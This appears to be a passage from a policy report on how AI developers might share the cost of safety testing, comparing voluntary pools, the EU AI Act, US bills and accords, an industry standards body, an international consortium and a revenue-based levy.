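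### A voluntary pool that falls apart

A pool can fail even when it is worth more to its members than it costs. In a hypothetical example, a test suite costs $6 million. Six developers value it at $2.5 million, $2 million, $1.5 million, $1 million, $0.5 million and $0.5 million. The total is $8 million, so together they would be $2 million better off if they built it. They agree to split the cost equally and let anyone leave who would lose money.

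| Members | Equal share | Who leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 | The two that value the suite at 5 |
| 4 | 15 | The one that values it at 10 |
| 3 | 20 | The one that values it at 15 |
| 2 | 30 | Both |

The pool collapses in this example even though a developer that would exactly break even stays. Everyone knows all the figures from the start, so this problem differs from the waiting problem that chemical companies faced, which came from not knowing how many others would register later.

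The smallest developers would each lose 5 by staying, so they would leave even if that meant never seeing the test, which is not free-riding. Free-riding becomes a problem if outsiders can use the test without joining. Then even the largest developer has a reason to leave, because it gains 15 as one of six paying members but 25 if it leaves and the other five still build the suite.

### Three changes to the pool

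The six developers could each pay three-quarters of what the suite is worth to them. The largest would pay 18.75 and the two smallest 3.75 each. Together, the six would raise the full 60, and each would still be better off than with no test.

But only the developers know what the suite is worth to them, and they have a reason to understate it. If the largest claimed a value of 10 instead of 25, its bill would fall from 18.75 to about 9.20. If the second-largest then also claimed 10, the stated values would add up to only 55, and the group would abandon a suite worth 80. Chemical companies could base shares on tonnage, which determined how much data each needed. AI developers could use revenue or computing power, but neither closely measures how much a company needs a particular test.

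Restricting access to paying members helps if each member's share of the cost is also in line with its benefit. A small developer that pays 3.75 for something worth 5 gains 1.25, and loses that gain if it leaves. Under an equal split, the smallest developers would still stay out, because they would have to pay 10 for the same thing.

But that gain is small, and outsiders get some of the benefit whatever the group does. Suppose the test leads a large developer to fix a dangerous model, and the added safety is worth 2 to the small developer. If the others would run the test without it, the small developer does better by leaving and getting that benefit without paying. With these shares, exclusion works only if less than about a quarter of the benefit reaches non-members.

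Excluding a developer from shared tests can also make members less safe. If five developers test their models carefully and a sixth releases an equally dangerous one for anyone to download, the five have achieved little. They might therefore want to give the sixth their test for free. A chemical company had no such reason to give away a study, because a competitor's ignorance about a solvent did not make the company's own solvent more dangerous.

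**No sale without test evidence.** Now suppose that a developer needs evidence from the suite to sell a model, and that losing the right to sell would cost each developer at least 30. Joining is then worth at least 35 to the smallest developers. All six will pay an equal share of 10, since building a separate suite would cost 60.

The same rule creates a risk of hold-up, because the group could charge a small developer almost 35 for access. Even a fair price could push out a newcomer. If a start-up expected to earn 4 from its model and valued the test itself at 2, it would leave the market rather than pay an equal share of about 8.60 as the seventh member, unless the group charged it less.

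The rule must also require AI developers to have the right to use the test, as REACH did for studies. If developers had to show test scores but could produce them with free, published questions, nobody would have to fund the questions.

### The EU's duties

The closest existing law is probably the EU's AI Act. According to *The EU's Real AI Leverage* (Christoph, 2026), developers whose general-purpose models pose what the Act calls systemic risk must evaluate the models, document the results and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

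These duties took effect in August 2025, a year before the AI Office gained the power to enforce them. Under the Act, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. It can also require the developer to restrict or withdraw a model.

Those powers make it risky to skip tests, but a developer doesn't need the AI Office's approval before a release, so the Act has no equivalent of "no data, no market". A company with a poor evaluation can keep selling until the Office notices and acts. The Act also leaves each developer to arrange and pay for its own tests, so it does little about companies that use published tests without helping to fund them.

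The Act does not cover models that nobody offers in the EU. It can also miss small distilled models, since these may need far less computing power. The Commission can designate such a model as a systemic risk, but only after somebody notices it.

Christoph also warned in February that there were few qualified evaluators and no agreed methods. A report written for the AI Office might therefore be of little use to a regulator in Ottawa or Singapore. He wanted every report to state the same basic facts, such as which version of the model the evaluators tested, what access they had and how they drew out its abilities. A developer could then prepare one report for several regulators. This would be a useful way to share one company's results among governments, but it would not split the cost of testing among companies.

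### Approval without a law in the United States

The US government has influenced AI model releases in 2026 without a licensing law. On 12 June, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Four lawmakers from both parties asked which technical evaluations and legal powers the department had relied on (Office of Congressman Sam Liccardo, *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls*, 2026).

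OpenAI then limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and got clearance for a broad release in July. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, considers this government approval in practice, although OpenAI formally agreed to it.

An official framework for reviewing models before release exists under Executive Order 14409, but it is voluntary. In August, five Democratic senators questioned the administration about what they considered opaque standards for judging a model's risk (Office of Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026).

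When approval is unpredictable, developers have a reason to stay on good terms with officials but little reason to pay for a particular test. Under REACH, an importer of 300 tonnes of solvent could look up which studies it needed, while an AI developer that does not know what evidence will satisfy the government cannot tell whether a share in a joint test would help it sell its products.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks but does not require them to get approval. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, argues that how California implements the law will matter well beyond the state.

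### The White House Accord

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary agreement with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

The companies and the administration's AI task force set the agreement's first deadlines on 3 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent committee of its board review its compliance.

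The auditors have no set date to finish their work, so a company could meet the deadline by signing a contract on 31 December, before the auditor had tested anything. The controls also may not cover all the usual dangerous capabilities. The White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* says they should stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, but the quoted parts do not mention help with biological weapons.

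Each company hires its own auditor, so six auditors could build six versions of the same test. If several companies chose the same auditor, it could reuse its methods and perhaps charge them less, but the published commitments don't require this.

The Accord is also not legally binding. Amazon and Microsoft belong to the Frontier Model Forum but have not signed the Accord, and neither have the Chinese developers. A company that stays out saves the cost of an auditor and risks mainly its reputation and its relations with the White House. This could change, since Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the administration was considering whether to make the commitments binding.

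### The bills in Congress

Three bills would go further, though none had become law by early December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) finds that each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, a system of evaluations and a government power to block dangerous models. The table's FRONTIER entries on audits and computing power come from the version introduced in July, described in Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) and Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The table's last column is partly inference.

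| Bill | What it would compel | Who would test | Whom it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER | Independent audits, risk plans and incident reports, but no binding federal safety standards | Independent verification organisations | Developers whose models took 10²⁶ operations or fewer to train |
| MONITOR | Government approval before an advanced model's release | Independent verification organisations | Possibly models that a company uses only internally |
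| SAFE AI | Government safety standards, with tests before internal or public use | Government evaluators inside the company | Everyone, for most duties, during the first 18 months |

MONITOR, which Senator Schiff introduced on 3 December, comes closest to "no data, no market". A developer could not release its model without approval, so it would have a strong reason to pay for acceptable evidence. Schiff had argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that only legislation could require independent monitoring of all companies.

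An older Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would similarly require developers above a computing threshold to submit their models to an Energy Department testing programme before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The senators were still pressing for a vote in September 2026, as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

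FRONTIER's July threshold is ten times the EU's, so a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations would have duties in Europe but not under that bill. The July version would also create a public register of large frontier developers, which the commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* describes as the first of its kind. The register would show who should pay for tests, much as the pre-registration lists did in chemicals, though it would have far fewer names.

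SAFE AI could also encourage developers to pay by making them liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions. A company that might have to pay damages has more reason to want a good test. In the example above, if liability made the suite worth 5 more to each developer, the two smallest would value it at 10, and all six could stay and pay equal shares. This assumes they could not get the test for free. The liability Hashim and colleagues describe covers what models do on their own, so it might add little to the value of a test for whether models help human attackers.

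*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes a proposed bill that would include civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. The emergency power would take effect almost immediately, but most of the other duties would start after a delay of 18 months. Many AI tests stop being useful sooner than that, so the first tests developers would have to take under the bill might not exist yet.

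All three bills would be hard to enforce against foreign developers of open-weight models. FRONTIER's July definition covers anyone in interstate or foreign commerce who trains a large enough model, which could include DeepSeek. But if DeepSeek published a model's parameters and ignored an American order, people who had downloaded the model would still have their copies. A regulator could stop American companies from hosting the model, which would at least give DeepSeek's business customers a reason to ask for test results.

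Companies that call for regulation may still want weak rules. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) examined a draft bill Anthropic had circulated in Congress and concluded that it was much weaker than FRONTIER. He thought it might even make blocking a dangerous model harder than it is now. In the example, a developer gains most from a rule that makes its rivals pay but requires little of the developer itself.

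### The planned Standards Authority

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning their own standards body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September that they hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. OpenAI had already confirmed that the three were working on such a body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

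The idea goes back at least to 14 July, when, according to the Chinese financial news site 金融界, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an American-led body modelled on FINRA, which regulates US brokerage firms (*谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局*, 2026).

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted the government involved. The White House drafted an executive order, but it lacked support within the administration, as Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. 李's fuller Chinese summary of The Information's story, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, adds that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had publicly opposed the plan. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first. Meta and Nvidia signed the voluntary Accord a few days after that story appeared, so they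 may object less to promises than to a new regulator.

The Authority would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents and certify auditors. Its planners had not decided whether it should also run tests itself. CAISI already does some of this work, but some of the planners doubted that it had enough resources for increasingly complex models, according to 李.

FINRA is an odd model for a voluntary body. American law requires most brokerages that deal with the public to join it, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. A brokerage that stayed out to avoid the fees would lose its business. The Authority would copy FINRA's structure without the law that makes firms join, and Stan notes that the Authority's enforcement powers are still undefined.

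Without such a law, the Authority's best answer to free-riding may be that the founders can tolerate it. In the example, the suite costs 60, and the three largest developers together value it at 60. They could build it alone but would gain nothing overall, while the three smaller developers would benefit without paying. The real founders may value common standards more than the example assumes, particularly if they expect a good test to prevent stricter regulation.

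The Authority could also persuade customers to demand its approval. If banks and hospitals bought only models that a certified auditor had checked, non-members would lose sales even without a new law. But this would also give the founders power over their competitors, because the Authority would set the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation. 李 reports that Meta and many open-source developers are not expected to be in the first round but could fall under the standards later if their models become capable enough.

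Meta could therefore free-ride on the Authority at first and later have to meet standards it had no part in writing. Some people in the industry already worry that the Authority will make it harder for others, especially open-source developers, to compete. An expensive test could also shut out start-ups, as could any test that the largest developers design.

Licensing at cost and giving outsiders a vote, as suggested earlier, would reduce this danger. Publishing the whole test would reduce it further, but it would expose the questions and make it harder for the founders to make others pay. The Authority would probably have to publish its standards and keep the most sensitive tasks secret.

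### An international consortium

Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI*, proposed a broader consortium of developers and outside evaluators. They listed six evaluators known to be working on large-scale risks in September 2023, and thought the field had too little variety and misdirected its effort. The consortium would decide which evaluations mattered most, delegate them and accredit the evaluators.

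They also wanted it to simplify communication. If six developers each deal separately with six evaluators, they need 36 sets of contracts and security checks, compared with 12 if all twelve organizations deal with one consortium. Evaluators could also stop duplicating one another's tests and work on neglected risks.

Coordination mainly reduces waste, and a cheaper test is easier to fund. If coordination cut the cost of the suite in the example from 60 to 30, an equal share would be 5 and all six developers would stay. But the smallest would only just break even, and if outsiders could use the test without paying, every member would still have a reason to leave. To keep its members, a consortium would need either benefits it could withhold from outsiders or governments that required its evaluations.

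Accreditation could help with companies that join but do poor work. A developer that picks its own evaluator can choose a lenient one, and evaluators that need customers may compete to be lenient. *An International Consortium for AI Risk Evaluations*, the shorter version of the proposal, lists such races to the bottom among the field's problems. A consortium could assign evaluators itself, so that developers could not choose lenient ones.

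Incumbents could still use accreditation against rivals. If they funded most of the consortium, they might accredit only a few expensive evaluators or book the evaluators' time in advance. A start-up with a finished model could then wait months for a test. Outside evaluators could provide some balance as members, but they might also profit from keeping new evaluators out. The consortium could publish its accreditation criteria, reserve some testing time for small developers and let any qualified evaluator apply.

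The 2023 plan was to write a final proposal and seek funding before creating the consortium. That order is sensible, but the first to pay must commit before they know who else will join.

### A levy for public testing

A government could instead charge every frontier developer a levy to fund building and running tests. It would not have to ask developers what a test was worth to them. Suppose the six in the example earn 40%, 30%, 15%, 10%, 4% and 1% of the industry's revenue. A levy proportional to revenue would charge them 24, 18, 9, 6, 2.4 and 0.6, for a total of 60, and none would pay more than the test was worth to it.

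Those figures favor the levy. If the largest developer had 60% of the revenue, it would owe 36 for a test it valued at 25. It could not leave the scheme, but it would have a good reason to lobby against the levy or move revenue to another country.

Some American proposals contain parts of this idea. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft from June that would have authorised $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, in addition to fees from licensing independent verifiers. According to Roll Call, CAISI would have evaluated American and foreign AI systems. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes that the July version of FRONTIER would also have let its new office collect fees to offset some of its expenses.

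The $100 million would have come from taxpayers and was meant for more than testing. It is roughly 30 times what the Frontier Model Forum has allocated in an average year, and would cover about 50 biology trials of the size described earlier. If developers had combined revenue of $100 billion, a 0.1% levy would raise the same amount. A start-up with revenue of $20 million would pay $20,000.

A levy also works better when companies refuse to cooperate. A public laboratory can download an open-weight model from DeepSeek and test it without DeepSeek's permission or money. DeepSeek would still be free-riding, but the public would at least learn whether its model was dangerous. To test a closed model, the laboratory would need the developer's help, so the law would have to require developers to provide access as well as pay the levy.

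A levy based on revenue is the least likely of the alternatives to raise small rivals' costs. A flat fee would be much worse for them. If each of six developers had to pay $5 million, a large one might spend less than 0.1% of its revenue, while our start-up would spend a quarter of its income. Incumbents might therefore support the levy publicly but privately argue for a flat fee or a high minimum payment.

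They could also influence how the money was spent. In the example, the two largest developers would supply 70% of the budget, and officials might hesitate to order tests that those companies disliked. Congress could limit this influence by fixing the rate in law and adding some general tax revenue, so that the testing body would not have to negotiate its budget with the companies whose models it tests.
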